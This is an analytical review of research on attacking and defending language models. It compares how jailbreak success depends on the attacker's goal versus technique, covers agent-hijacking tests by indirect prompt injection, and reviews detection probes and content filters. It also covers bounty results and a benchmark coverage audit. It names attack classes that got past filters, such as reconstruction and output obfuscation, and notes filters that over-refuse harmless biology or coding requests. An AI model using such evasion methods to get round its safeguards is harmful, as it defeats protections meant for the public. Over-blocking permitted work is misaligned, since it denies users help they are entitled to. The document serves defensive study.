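The hazard figures have a different weakness, which is their small sample size. Each hazard has only 192 plain responses, from 24 seeds and eight models. Three were unsafe for violent crime (1.56%) and 39 for sexual content (20.31%). A difference that large is probably real, but the order of the hazards in between could easily change with other seeds.

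Each hazard has about 2,100 responses under attack, but they still come from the same 24 seeds. If a seed's rate of unsafe responses typically differs from its hazard's average by about 12 percentage points, chance in the selection of seeds could produce the whole spread between hazards.

To choose the seeds, Maple and colleagues screened about 12,000 prompts on twelve models and kept those that at least two models had answered unsafely. They ranked these prompts by how many models had answered safely, and two reviewers chose from the top 75 for each hazard. Because they filtered every hazard's prompts by difficulty in the same way, the hazards probably look more alike than they are. A random sample of requests might show a larger effect of the attacker's goal.

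### The judge's errors

When Maple and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels, it wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. Those error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. If they did, the share of responses flagged as unsafe would be

37.9% + 45.7% × the true unsafe share

and so could never fall below 37.9%. The benchmark's overall rate under attack was 18.65%, and even role-play reached only 35.7%.

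The responses used for calibration must therefore differ from those in the benchmark. They came from 15 other seeds, ten attacks and twelve models, and one reviewer labelled most of the 859. The judge's error rate on the benchmark is unknown.

If the judge's error rate were the same everywhere, it would shrink the differences between hazards and between techniques in the same proportion, so it wouldn't affect whether success varied more by goal or by technique. Errors that depended on the form of the response would be more serious. Maple and colleagues warn that errors may vary with length and format, which a jailbreak technique can change a great deal, and the attack they had to drop suggests that this is a real problem. Role-play and wrappers may appear more successful than other techniques partly because the judge misclassifies stories and structured text.

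Role-play also leads when people do the judging, though, so its lead probably isn't only a judging error. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) had 18 people rate answers from four models to 363 harmful prompts, with and without images. Role-play was the only named technique that clearly beat the comparison technique of adding distracting text, with about three times the odds of success. Openly telling the model to ignore its instructions did worse than adding distracting text, which fits the low MLCommons score for direct overrides.

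### Three Claude models

A much larger set of goals gives a different answer. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and later added Fable 5.1. Another AI model generated the attacks, using four families of technique:

- *Tree search* tries several rewordings at once, develops the promising ones and drops the rest.
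- *Iterative refinement* keeps rewriting a prompt in response to the target's refusals.
- *One-shot persuasion* reframes the request once, for example by appealing to authority, without any feedback.
- *Static disguises* apply a fixed change, such as an encoding or a ready-made role-play template.

An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, all from different companies, found the answer harmful.

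| Technique | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative refinement (incomplete) | 7.66% | 4.70% | No test |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | No test |

The technique clearly matters, but success still varied by goal when requests were disguised. Tree search against Opus 4.8 succeeded on 18.6% of child-safety requests and 3.3% of intellectual-property requests.

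The table below splits the variation in Franco's published success rates between goal and technique. It covers tree search and persuasion, the two families of technique that Franco ran in full against all three models. It weights each of the 20 combinations of technique and harm category equally. The last column shows the variation that neither goal nor technique explains alone, which arises because a technique works unusually well or badly for a particular harm.

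| Model | Technique | Harm category | Particular pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 42% | 40% | 18% |
| Fable 5 | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Fable 5.1 | 2% | 90% | 8% |

Attack success varies about equally by goal and by technique for Opus 4.8, and more by technique for Fable 5. For Fable 5.1, it varies almost entirely by goal, because persuasion worked nearly as well as tree search. Both families of techniques succeeded on about 1% of cybersecurity requests and on 11% to 16% of requests about criminal and economic harm.

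The result also depends on which techniques are tested. Adding static disguises raises technique's share of the variation in attack success to 62% for Opus 4.8 and 57% for Fable 5. The models are the same, but static disguises almost never work, so including them makes the choice of technique look more important. Technique will explain a lot of the variation in any benchmark with many obsolete attacks and a few good ones.

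Franco's absolute rates are uncertain because the judge panel saw only answers that an automated scorer had already flagged, so it couldn't recover successes the scorer had missed. Franco also used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the two earlier models, which makes comparisons between them less reliable. Comparing harm categories within one model avoids that problem.

### Why the goal matters more for some models

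Under attack, failure rates became similar across the MLCommons hazards but still differed widely across Franco's harm categories. One likely reason is that developers protect some categories better than others, and those differences disappear in a weak model because attacks succeed in every category. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) tested ten models in longer conversations and found this pattern. The most vulnerable models failed in nearly every category, while the more resistant MiniMax M2 failed on 10% of requests about violence and 70% of those about privacy.

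Developers seem to share some priorities. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) found stronger resistance to requests that directly threatened human life than to other kinds. The MLCommons results for plain requests fit this only partly, since models did well on violent crime and weapons but not on suicide and self-harm.

Other differences are particular to one model. Franco's attacks succeeded on 21.9% of exploit development requests against Opus 4.8 and on none against Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. For psychological manipulation, the rate against Fable 5.1 was 45.6%, the highest for any subcategory in the study. A harm category that explains much of the variation today may therefore explain much less after the next round of safety training.

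### Hijacked agents

With agents, the goal can affect success in another way, because the agent has to complete the attacker's task as well as attempt it. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published tests of indirect prompt injection against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet while it did ordinary jobs, such as handling email.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* breaks down hijacking success rates by the attacker's task. The average across five tasks was 57%, but the rate was much higher for some tasks and much lower for others. Attackers often got the agent to download and run a malicious script, but seldom got it to send out the user's largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom.

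The ransom task has several steps, so the agent may have failed partway through without refusing. A low success rate for a goal can therefore mean the goal is hard to accomplish. Difficulty gives less lasting protection than refusal because agents keep getting more capable.

Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed. Attacks must have failed nearly every time for some combinations of task and setting, so the differences weren't mainly luck.

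The technique mattered at least as much in these tests. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time on user tasks the testers had not used to develop it.

Newer tests have replaced these as a measure of how vulnerable agents are. CAISI helped analyse a public contest with 13 more recent models, which it describes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The organisers have since repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

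However, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the contest's results by model, type of agent and strategy, so they don't replace CAISI's breakdown by task. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models, but only from 2.5% to 4.8% across types of agent. Of the 27 strategies, 24 had rates between 3.0% and 4.3%.

Technique may matter more than this suggests, because the average attempt carried about four strategy labels. If a strong strategy and a weak one often appear in the same attempt, their average success rates will be similar even if only the strong one helps the attack succeed. The most effective strategies also differed between types of agent, which an overall average does not show.

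An earlier contest gives results for goal and route together. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers 1.8 million attempts against 22 models.

| What the attacker wanted | Direct attack by the user | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| Leak confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Adopt a conflicting objective | 7.0% | No figure |

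Attack success varied more by route than by goal. Direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time overall, and indirect ones 27.1%. But the effect of route depended on the goal. Prohibited actions were the hardest goal to achieve directly and the easiest to achieve through planted instructions. Their combined success rate of 15.9% overstates the risk from direct attacks and badly understates it for a company that lets strangers send text to its agent. Participants chose what to attack and how, so some of the difference may reflect where the more skilled participants focused.

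### Differences between individual prompts

Goal and technique together leave much of the variation in attack success unexplained. Ford and colleagues' statistical model accounted for technique, harm category, language and the AI system under test, but large differences between individual prompts remained. A prompt one standard deviation above the average had almost six times the average odds of success, a bigger advantage than role-play had over adding distractions. The study used only three broad harm categories, so finer ones might explain some of the remaining variation.

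The effect of a technique also changed with the language. Role-play's odds of success in Mexican Spanish were less than half those in English, while prompts that used a harmful image were more effective in Spanish. The researchers think that safety-trained models respond differently to persuasive language in English and Spanish, although they can't rule out that translation weakened some of the prompts. A developer who tested only in English would have overestimated the danger of role-play in Spanish and underestimated that of images.

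## Which categories hold up against new attacks

A category can hold up against a new attack in two ways. The attack may *fit* the category without any change to its definition. Or what developers have learned about the category may *transfer*, so that a defence built for it, or a success rate measured on it, also applies to the new attack. People call both "generalizing", but either can happen without the other.

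New attacks fit easily into broad categories, but a defence against one attack in a broad category may not work against others. NIST's "integrity violation" covers almost any attack that turns a system against its purpose, yet a filter that keeps an assistant from summarising a report wrongly may do nothing to stop it from running an attacker's code. Defences carry over better within a narrow category, such as prompts written in one particular cipher. A filter that decodes that cipher will probably catch future prompts that use it, but a new cipher needs a new category.

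Goal categories do well on fit. MITRE has added few tactics to ATLAS, while its list of techniques has grown quickly. Transfer is harder to judge, partly because it is easy to mistake which categories an experiment tests. An experiment tests goal categories when it keeps a familiar goal and changes the technique, and technique categories when it does the reverse. Suppose the supplier of the broker's assistant has trained a filter against data leaks, using planted emails and encoded requests as examples. If the filter also stops an attacker who uses role-play to get a file, the category "data leak" has held up. If the attacker instead plants an email to make the assistant mislead a client, and the filter stops that, the result counts in favour of the category "planted email".

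### The Pyramid of Pain

The Pyramid of Pain, which the security specialist David Bianco published in March 2013, is a well-known argument in network defence about which kinds of knowledge last. It ranks the clues defenders use to recognise an intruder by how much trouble their detection causes the intruder. From bottom to top, the clues are hash values (short fingerprints calculated from a file), IP addresses, domain names, traces left on networks and computers, the intruder's tools, and the intruder's tactics, techniques and procedures.

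An intruder can change a file's hash by altering a single character and can easily move to a new IP address, but changing behaviour is much harder. Sqrrl's *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1* calls tactics, techniques and procedures "sticky and expensive for an adversary to change", and concludes that security tools that detect them do more damage to attackers. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes a method that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense built on the same idea in 2023.

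The Pyramid gives good reason to classify attacks by technique instead of by surface style. A filter that blocks the exact wording of a known jailbreak is like a list of hashes, and one that recognises role-play in any wording should last longer. But the Pyramid doesn't compare techniques with goals. Its top level combines techniques with MITRE's tactics, which are intermediate goals, and it omits end harms.

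The Pyramid also assumes that changing technique is hard, which is less true of jailbreaks. Spies may need months to learn a new way into a network, but a jailbreaker can copy a published cipher in a minute. The random combinations that Timm and colleagues tested show that a program can assemble new mixtures without any skill. A jailbreaker can't easily change the information they want, so by the Pyramid's logic, a defence that recognises forbidden information should be harder to avoid than one that recognises a trick. Bianco didn't claim this himself, but it extends his argument.

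The higher levels also produce more false alarms. A matching hash almost certainly identifies a known file, but many innocent employees do things that look like an intruder's behaviour. Similarly, many novelists use role-play and many chemistry students ask about poisons for legitimate reasons.

### New methods on familiar requests

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested whether jailbreaks that look different have something in common inside a model. Earlier researchers had suggested that they do, in which case one simple defence might work against them all.

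The researchers applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, producing a dataset of 10,800 attempts, and ran them on five small open-weight models. An automated judge recorded which attempts succeeded. The researchers then trained *probes*, small classifiers that use a model's internal state after it has processed the prompt, but before it has written anything, to predict whether the jailbreak will work.

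The probes did well on attack methods included in their training data. Kirch and colleagues then withheld each of the ten most successful attacks from training in turn and tested the probes on it. The last column gives ranges because they tested three probe designs.

| Model | Accuracy on familiar methods | Mean accuracy on withheld methods |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Over 80% | 55% to 62% |
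| Llama 3.2 3B | Over 80% | 55% to 64% |
| Ministral 8B | Over 80% | 74% to 79% |
| Gemma 7B | At least 70% | 47% to 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | At least 70% | 41% to 51% |

For most of the models, the probes did little better than chance on an attack method they weren't trained on, and some did worse. Kirch and colleagues conclude that transfer is specific to the family of attack and that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt.

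The design makes this fairly convincing because it rules out unfamiliar goals as the cause of the drop. Each request appears with many methods, so when the researchers withheld a method, its requests were still in the training data in other forms.

The size of the drop is less certain. Kirch and colleagues balanced the main training data so that half of the attempts succeeded. If a withheld method succeeded much more or less often than that, a probe could score badly because it predicted the wrong number of successes, even if it had learned something useful about which prompts were dangerous. The researchers also acknowledge that the methods may share features their probes were too simple to find.

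Two of the researchers' results hint that different jailbreaks have something in common. First, the probes transferred much better on Ministral, which the researchers describe as the model without explicit safety training. Perhaps jailbreaks differ mainly in how they get around that training, and so differ less on a model without it. Second, the researchers used the probes to push a model's internal state away from the pattern linked to successful jailbreaks. On 100 plain harmful requests, the most effective version cut the average compliance rate from 21.0% to 4.8%, so what the probes learned from jailbreaks also affected requests with no jailbreak in them.

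*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) gives some support to the idea that families matter. It tested a detector that reads the text of prompts, withholding one type of jailbreak at a time from the training data. The detector's performance fell most on appeals to ethics, the type least like the others in meaning. Three of the other types belonged to a single group, privilege escalation, so when the researchers withheld one of them, the other two stayed in the training data. How new an attack is to a detector depends on what else was in its training data, and a taxonomy with good families should help predict that.

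### Giving a detector the taxonomy

If technique categories capture something general, describing them to a detector should help it recognise attacks. *Guarding the Guardrails* tested this with GPT-5, using 91 successful jailbreaks from a challenge in which 48 students attacked a small Italian model. GPT-5 read the user's side of each conversation and judged whether the user was attempting a jailbreak, once without the taxonomy and once with it.

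GPT-5's detection rate rose from 65.9% without the taxonomy to 78.0% with it. It caught 58 of the jailbreaks both times and missed 18 both times. It caught 13 only with the taxonomy and two only without it. If the taxonomy made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 13 to two would occur less than 1% of the time, so the improvement is probably real for this set of conversations.

It's less clear that the categories themselves caused the improvement. In a second task, GPT-5 had to name the techniques that were likely to make the model comply. It found 22% of the correct labels for the seven families without the taxonomy, and only 26% with it. At the two finer levels, the figures rose from 14% to 20% and from 17% to 23%. Because GPT-5 still missed about three quarters of the families, it probably didn't improve at detection by matching each attack to its description. Seeing a long list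 of jailbreak techniques may have made it more likely to flag prompts as attacks.

The test didn't settle this because it included no harmless conversations. A detector that labeled every user an attacker would have scored 100%. The gain also varied with the attacker's goal, from 29.4% for attempts to make the model state falsehoods to almost nothing for requests for advice on non-physical harm.

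The experiment doesn't test new attacks either, because the researchers had refined their taxonomy using the same challenge that supplied the conversations. To test whether the taxonomy helps with new techniques, they would need to remove a family of techniques from the description and check whether GPT-5 still caught them.

### Filters trained on forbidden content

Anthropic has instead described what a model must not produce and trained filters to recognise it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a *constitution*, a list of rules in ordinary language for which kinds of content are permitted or forbidden. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry but forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training uses the rules to write many example requests and answers. The researchers then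 train two filters on these examples, one to check what users send and the other to check the model's answer as it appears.

This defence is organised by goal, in the sense of a hazard category. To test it against new techniques, Sharma and colleagues built 5,681 jailbreak attempts from components they had kept out of training. All the attempts sought answers to the same ten questions about chemical weapons. Some used new jailbreaks, and some were designed to beat filters of this kind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of the attempts without the filters and 95% with them. No single text transformation got answers to all ten questions.

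Anthropic's filters held up against new techniques, whereas the probes that Kirch and colleagues tested transferred poorly, even though both groups kept the requests fixed and changed only the technique. The most likely explanation is that the two defences had to detect different things. The probes had to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed, and recognising harm didn't help because every request in the dataset was harmful. The filters only had to recognise forbidden content, which stays more or less the same when the technique changes. It also helped that the filters had access to the model's answer.

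A later Anthropic experiment supports this explanation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of tool as the Kirch study, a simple probe, to Claude's internal state, but trained it to recognise harmful exchanges. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work they had not used in training. Only about 1.4% of the attempts both got a harmful answer and escaped the probe. The attackers' techniques may still have appeared in the training data, so this is an easier test than withholding a whole method. Even so, whether a detector transfers to new attacks seems to depend more on what it is trained to recognise than on how sophisticated it is.

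A developer who sorts attacks by goal still needs to consider techniques, because these filters were trained on many of them. The constitution determined what the filters looked for, and training on varied techniques taught them to recognize it when it was disguised. Sharma and colleagues translated and paraphrased their examples, applied known jailbreaks to them and combined several changes at once. They also gave a language model descriptions of jailbreaking techniques and had it write new attacks. Filters trained with more transformations generally did better.

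### Techniques that got past the filters

Attackers can adapt to a live system, unlike a fixed set of prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues retrained a model against their own jailbreaks, and it resisted prompts from other runs of their search, but a fresh search against it still found many that worked. The defence did not fully transfer to these new attacks, even though all of them fitted existing categories on both axes.

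Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of their system, of whom an estimated 183 were active. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would make the system answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody had got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

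Results varied widely within the category, though. Attacks succeeded on the most resistant question in only four of the submitted reports, and on the least resistant in more than 30. Although all ten questions belonged to the same broad category and were protected by the same filters, the success rate on one would have been a poor predictor of the rate on another. A goal category, like a technique category, can be too broad for results to transfer within it.

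Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that someone found a universal jailbreak for the first generation of filters in a bounty programme. In further tests, Cunningham and colleagues identified two classes of attack that could evade the filters. *Reconstruction* attacks scatter a harmful request across harmless-looking material and have the model put it back together. *Output obfuscation* attacks get the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so well that it makes no sense to anyone who hasn't seen the request.

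These attacks try to get information about weapons, so they fit the hazard category perfectly, but the filters built for that category missed them. Reconstruction wasn't a new technique. *Guarding the Guardrails* lists splitting a request into fragments under "cognitive overload" and links it to research from 2023. A developer with a good list of techniques would have had a name for the weakness before attackers exploited it, but would still have needed to build a defence.

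The repair came from understanding how the attacks worked. The old system checked requests and answers separately, so an attacker could make each look harmless alone. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two filters with one that checks the answer together with the request. The list of forbidden content didn't need to change, because the weakness came from checking the two separately.

The researchers later reduced the compute the system needs by using a small filter to select which exchanges a larger one checks, and then by using a probe for the first check. They count a *high-risk vulnerability* whenever an attack gets answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight target questions.

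| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a probe and filter together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The single filter for the whole exchange had less than half as many vulnerabilities per attempt as the separate filters, but that rate is based on only two vulnerabilities. If the two systems were equally strong, a gap at least that large in favour of the new one would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. This is better evidence that reading both sides of the exchange helps, though the questions, payments and guarded models also changed between rounds.

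No participant found a universal jailbreak for the last system in the table. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme found one for the second-to-last system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Avoiding a content filter can also make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks that split up requests and disguised answers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. A jailbreaker who changes technique may therefore get a worse answer, a kind of "pain" that Bianco's Pyramid doesn't include, since an intruder who changes tools can still steal the same file. The gap between the two results is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find techniques that reduce accuracy even less.

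### The cost in refused requests

A filter can stop every new technique by refusing everything, so the share of attacks it blocks means little without the share of harmless requests it refuses. The first system that Sharma and colleagues let attackers test refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, too much for a commercial product. Their improved filters blocked 95% of the withheld attacks, while raising refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and adding 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

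The last system in the table refused 0.05% of queries during a month of live traffic. It was harder to break than the separate filters and refused less often, so better engineering can improve robustness and refusal rate together.

However, an average over all traffic doesn't show which users the refusals affect most. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals for questions about chemistry. Most users never ask about chemistry, so a filter could block a large share of a chemist's work and hardly change the average.

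Claude Fable 5 is a more extreme example. When Anthropic launched the model in June 2026, it said that safeguards on certain topics would pass queries to a less capable model in less than 5% of sessions on average. But the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It considered the model capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, and thought a very broad filter was the quickest safe way to release it for everything else.

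By August, Anthropic had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the filter. In its tests, this cut biology queries passed to the weaker model by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so professional biologists still couldn't use Fable 5 for most of their research. Programmers have had a milder version of this problem with another new filter, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

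The biology filter's broad goal category, "anything about biology", is very likely to hold up against new techniques, because an attacker has to hide the whole subject and not just the harmful part. But the category also includes nearly everyone with a legitimate biology question. As Anthropic narrows the filter, it has to distinguish more finely between vaccine researchers and weapon makers, which gives attackers more room to pose as researchers.

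Filters that detect techniques also have false alarms, but these affect different people. A filter for role-play would annoy novelists and game players, whatever they were writing about. A fair comparison of goal-based and technique-based filters would hold the share of harmless requests refused constant and measure which kind stops more new attacks. *Guarding the Guardrails* can't be compared with Anthropic's results this way because it gives no figure for false alarms.

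### New goals on familiar techniques

There is less evidence about the reverse case, in which a known technique serves a new goal. Anthropic's method isn't designed for it. A constitution about chemical weapons doesn't give a filter any rules for blocking fraud, and Sharma and colleagues used different constitutions for their two main experiments. Once someone has thought of the new goal, writing rules for it is quick compared with collecting thousands of real attacks.

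The best evidence comes from models that read images as well as text. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) starts from the idea that a jailbreak moves a model's internal state in a particular direction, away from refusal. A defence can estimate that direction from examples and remove the movement. The researchers used five categories of harm: animal harm, financial harm, privacy violations, self-harm and violence. For each category, they estimated the direction from 50 successful jailbreaks and 50 refusals, then tested the defence on the other four.

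The defence carried over well to the other four categories, where its average success rates for attacks were within 1.8 percentage points of those for the researchers' standard version. This suggests that a jailbreak has much the same internal effect on this model whatever the request is about. Together with Kirch and colleagues' results, it points to jailbreaks differing inside a model more by method than by goal. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because one study measured blocked attacks on an image-reading model and the other measured predictions on text models.

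The defence also protected against some categories better than others, even though it transferred well. When the researchers estimated the direction from self-harm, attacks still succeeded 24.6% of the time for financial harm but only 3.8% for animal harm. A developer who tested the defence on only one of those categories would have badly misjudged how well it worked on the other.

Some tests of a technique cover only one goal. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors that read a model's internal state, found this problem in a public collection of jailbreaks. In one family of attacks, every prompt contained the same underlying request, and the prompts differed mainly in the string added to the end. A detector could have scored well on that family by learning to recognise the request. The researchers made a new version with 850 different harmful requests under the same type of attack, and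 also tested the requests without the added string. Comparing results on the three sets can show whether a detector recognises the technique, the original request, or harmful requests in general.

### A test that compares the two axes

To compare goal and technique categories fairly, researchers would need to withhold categories of both kinds from the same defence's training. They would start by pairing every technique with every goal and training the defence on examples of each pair. This would give a baseline for how well it blocks new prompts that use the pairs it was trained on.

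Next they would remove one technique from the training data while keeping all the goals, retrain the defence and test it on the missing technique. The *loss* is the drop in the share of attacks blocked, compared with the baseline for the same cells. Then they would put the technique back, remove one goal while keeping all the techniques, and measure the loss the same way. Repeating this for every technique and every goal would give an average loss for each axis.

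The numbers below are invented. They describe two filters that each block 90% of attacks when nothing is missing from their training. Filter A learned to spot attempts at manipulation, and filter B learned to spot forbidden content.

| Filter | Missing from training | Blocked at baseline | Blocked when missing | Loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (manipulation) | Role-play | 90% | 55% | 35 |
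| A (manipulation) | Fraud | 90% | 82% | 8 |
| B (forbidden content) | Role-play | 90% | 85% | 5 |
| B (forbidden content) | Fraud | 90% | 30% | 60 |

Technique categories hold up better for filter A. A developer who knows that the filter stops role-play in general can expect it to stop role-play aimed at a new kind of fraud, but has to retest it whenever a new technique appears. Goal categories hold up better for filter B, whose developer can worry less about new techniques but has to retest it whenever the list of forbidden content grows.

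If real defences behave like this, which axis better predicts new attacks depends on what the defence recognises. A company that uses both kinds of filter needs both kinds of category to know when its old results no longer apply. The published evidence so far fits this pattern. Anthropic's filters resemble B, and the image-model defence resembles A in how well it transfers to new goals.

For a fair test, the researchers would have to keep the amount of training data equal, since removing one of four techniques takes away a quarter of the data, while removing one of 20 goals takes away a twentieth. They would also have to set each version of the filter to refuse the same share of harmless requests. The result would still depend on how narrow the categories are. A filter trained on nine ciphers will do almost as well without the tenth, but may do much worse without any examples of encoding.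 Reporting both results would show which level of the taxonomy a developer can rely on.

None of the studies in this section withheld both goals and techniques. Kirch and colleagues withheld techniques but never goals. The study of image-reading models withheld harm categories and also tried its defence on other datasets, where the results stayed within 1.7 percentage points. That comes close to testing both, but a dataset isn't the same as a technique, since two datasets can use similar attacks and one dataset can contain several kinds.

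Researchers could run the missing half of this comparison with fairly little computing, using data that Kirch and colleagues have already collected. The 300 requests in that data appear under many different attack methods, so researchers could sort them by type of harm, withhold one type at a time and retrain the probes. The original experiments took about 60 hours of computing on graphics processors. The result would apply only to five small models, but it would compare classification by goal and by technique on the same attacks, with the same probes and judge.

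## What a claim of coverage can mean

A coverage figure is the total weight of the covered attacks divided by the total weight of all the attacks on a list. It depends on which attacks are listed, what counts as covering one, and how much weight each one gets.

Suppose the supplier of the broker's assistant lists five kinds of attack: encoded requests, role-play, false claims of authority, long distracting text and planted emails. It tests the first four and reports 80% coverage. The same assistant could get a different figure, with no error in the arithmetic, if the supplier counted differently. If it replaced "encoded requests" with six separate ciphers and tested all six, the list would have ten items and the figure would be 90%. If it counted an attack as covered only when the assistant resisted nearly every attempt, and the assistant did so for two of the original five, the figure would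 be 40%. If it counted the four tested kinds but weighted all five by how often the broker could expect them, and planted emails made up half, the figure would be 50%.

"Covered" can mean that someone ran a test, that a defence exists or that the defence worked. Only the third meaning is much use to a buyer judging protection, but most published figures use one of the first two.

### An audit of six benchmarks

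An audit from May 2026 shows how far these choices can change a figure. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined public benchmarks to find out which kinds of attack on language models they test. The researchers started with 932 papers and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro extract every named attack on a finished model, leaving out attacks on training. This produced 6,366 mentions, which they reduced to 2,521 groups by merging different names for the same attack.

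They sorted the groups into a taxonomy with 507 leaves. The papers supplied examples for 401 of these. The researchers added the other 106 from the wider security literature and their own reasoning about what attackers could do.

They then placed every leaf in a grid of four targets and six techniques. The targets come from STRIDE, an established checklist of threats to software, and describe what the attacker is after. Each technique column corresponds to a defence that the attack gets around:

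- *Instructional* attacks upset the order of priority among a model's instructions.
- *Persuasion* attacks get around safety training by manipulation or deception.
- *Obfuscation* attacks get past filters on the input.
- *Cross-modal* attacks use images or sound against safeguards built for text.
- *Indirect injection* crosses the boundary between trusted and untrusted material.
- *Model internals* attacks exploit or interfere with the model's inner workings while it runs.

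The numbers in the grid are leaves. "Full" and "partial" mark the cells that at least one benchmark covers.

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | 78 (partial) | 108 (full) | 125 (full) | 53 (partial) | 0 | 13 |
| System and tool hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (full) | 0 |
| Information exfiltration | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (full) | 13 |
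| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The coverage comes from three main benchmarks. HarmBench tests 18 jailbreak methods, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo test indirect injection against agents. Iyer and colleagues counted a cell as fully covered if a benchmark had at least five methods or a dedicated set of tests for it, and as partially covered if the benchmark had one to four methods. They also checked three smaller jailbreak benchmarks, which covered no additional cells.

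### Several correct percentages

| What counts as covered | Every cell has equal weight | Every leaf has equal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Full or partial coverage | 6 of 24 (25%) | 409 of 507 (81%) |
| Full coverage only | 4 of 24 (17%) | 278 of 507 (55%) |

Iyer and colleagues report a headline coverage of 25%. They also report that coverage falls to four cells if partial coverage is excluded, and rises to about 80% if each cell is weighted by its number of leaves. The 55% follows from their leaf counts. The percentages differ so much because the benchmarks concentrate on the cells that researchers have divided most finely.

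Iyer and colleagues prefer to give every cell the same weight. They argue that the number of leaves reflects how much researchers have studied an area, not how dangerous it is, and that service disruption has few leaves because few people work on it. That is a good objection to the 80% figure, but equal weighting is also a choice. It gives the 125 leaves for obfuscated jailbreaks no more influence than the single leaf for obfuscated service disruption, and there is no evidence that the two cells pose the same risk.

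The 25% also depends on how the researchers divided the rows and columns. Splitting them further could raise the figure, although the researchers state that it could only lower it. Suppose someone divided safety bypass into five rows, one per hazard, and HarmBench tested its four kinds of technique in all of them. The grid would have 48 cells, 22 of them covered, and the figure would rise to 46%.

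The 80% is the easiest to misread, because a covered cell can contain leaves that no one has tested. HarmBench's 18 methods can match at most 18 of the 364 leaves in its four cells, or about 5%. Most of its obfuscation methods use automated search to find strings that make a model comply. A model's resistance to those strings may be weak evidence that it resists ciphers, which belong in the same cell.

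The grades also leave room for judgement. The audit gives AdvBench, one of the smaller benchmarks, full coverage of obfuscated jailbreaks for a single method, but gives HarmBench only partial coverage for three instructional methods. This doesn't affect the totals, since HarmBench also covers the obfuscation cell.

### Shared cells and empty cells

The two agent benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, cover exactly the same two cells, and HarmBench shares no cells with either. Iyer and colleagues write that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common, but this is true only of HarmBench compared with the other two. The three smaller benchmarks fall entirely within HarmBench's part of the grid, so the six benchmarks form two clusters, with a good deal of duplication inside each.

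The empty areas are more useful to a developer than the percentages. None of the six benchmarks tests service disruption by any technique, and regrouping the techniques wouldn't change that. Adding more prompts wouldn't help much, because the existing benchmarks judge the content of an answer. One published attack made models use up to 46 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) while their answers stayed correct. A judge reading only the answers would record no failure, so a benchmark for such attacks has to measure delay and cost.

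Model internals is the other gap. Many of these attacks need access that a benchmark made of prompts can't provide.

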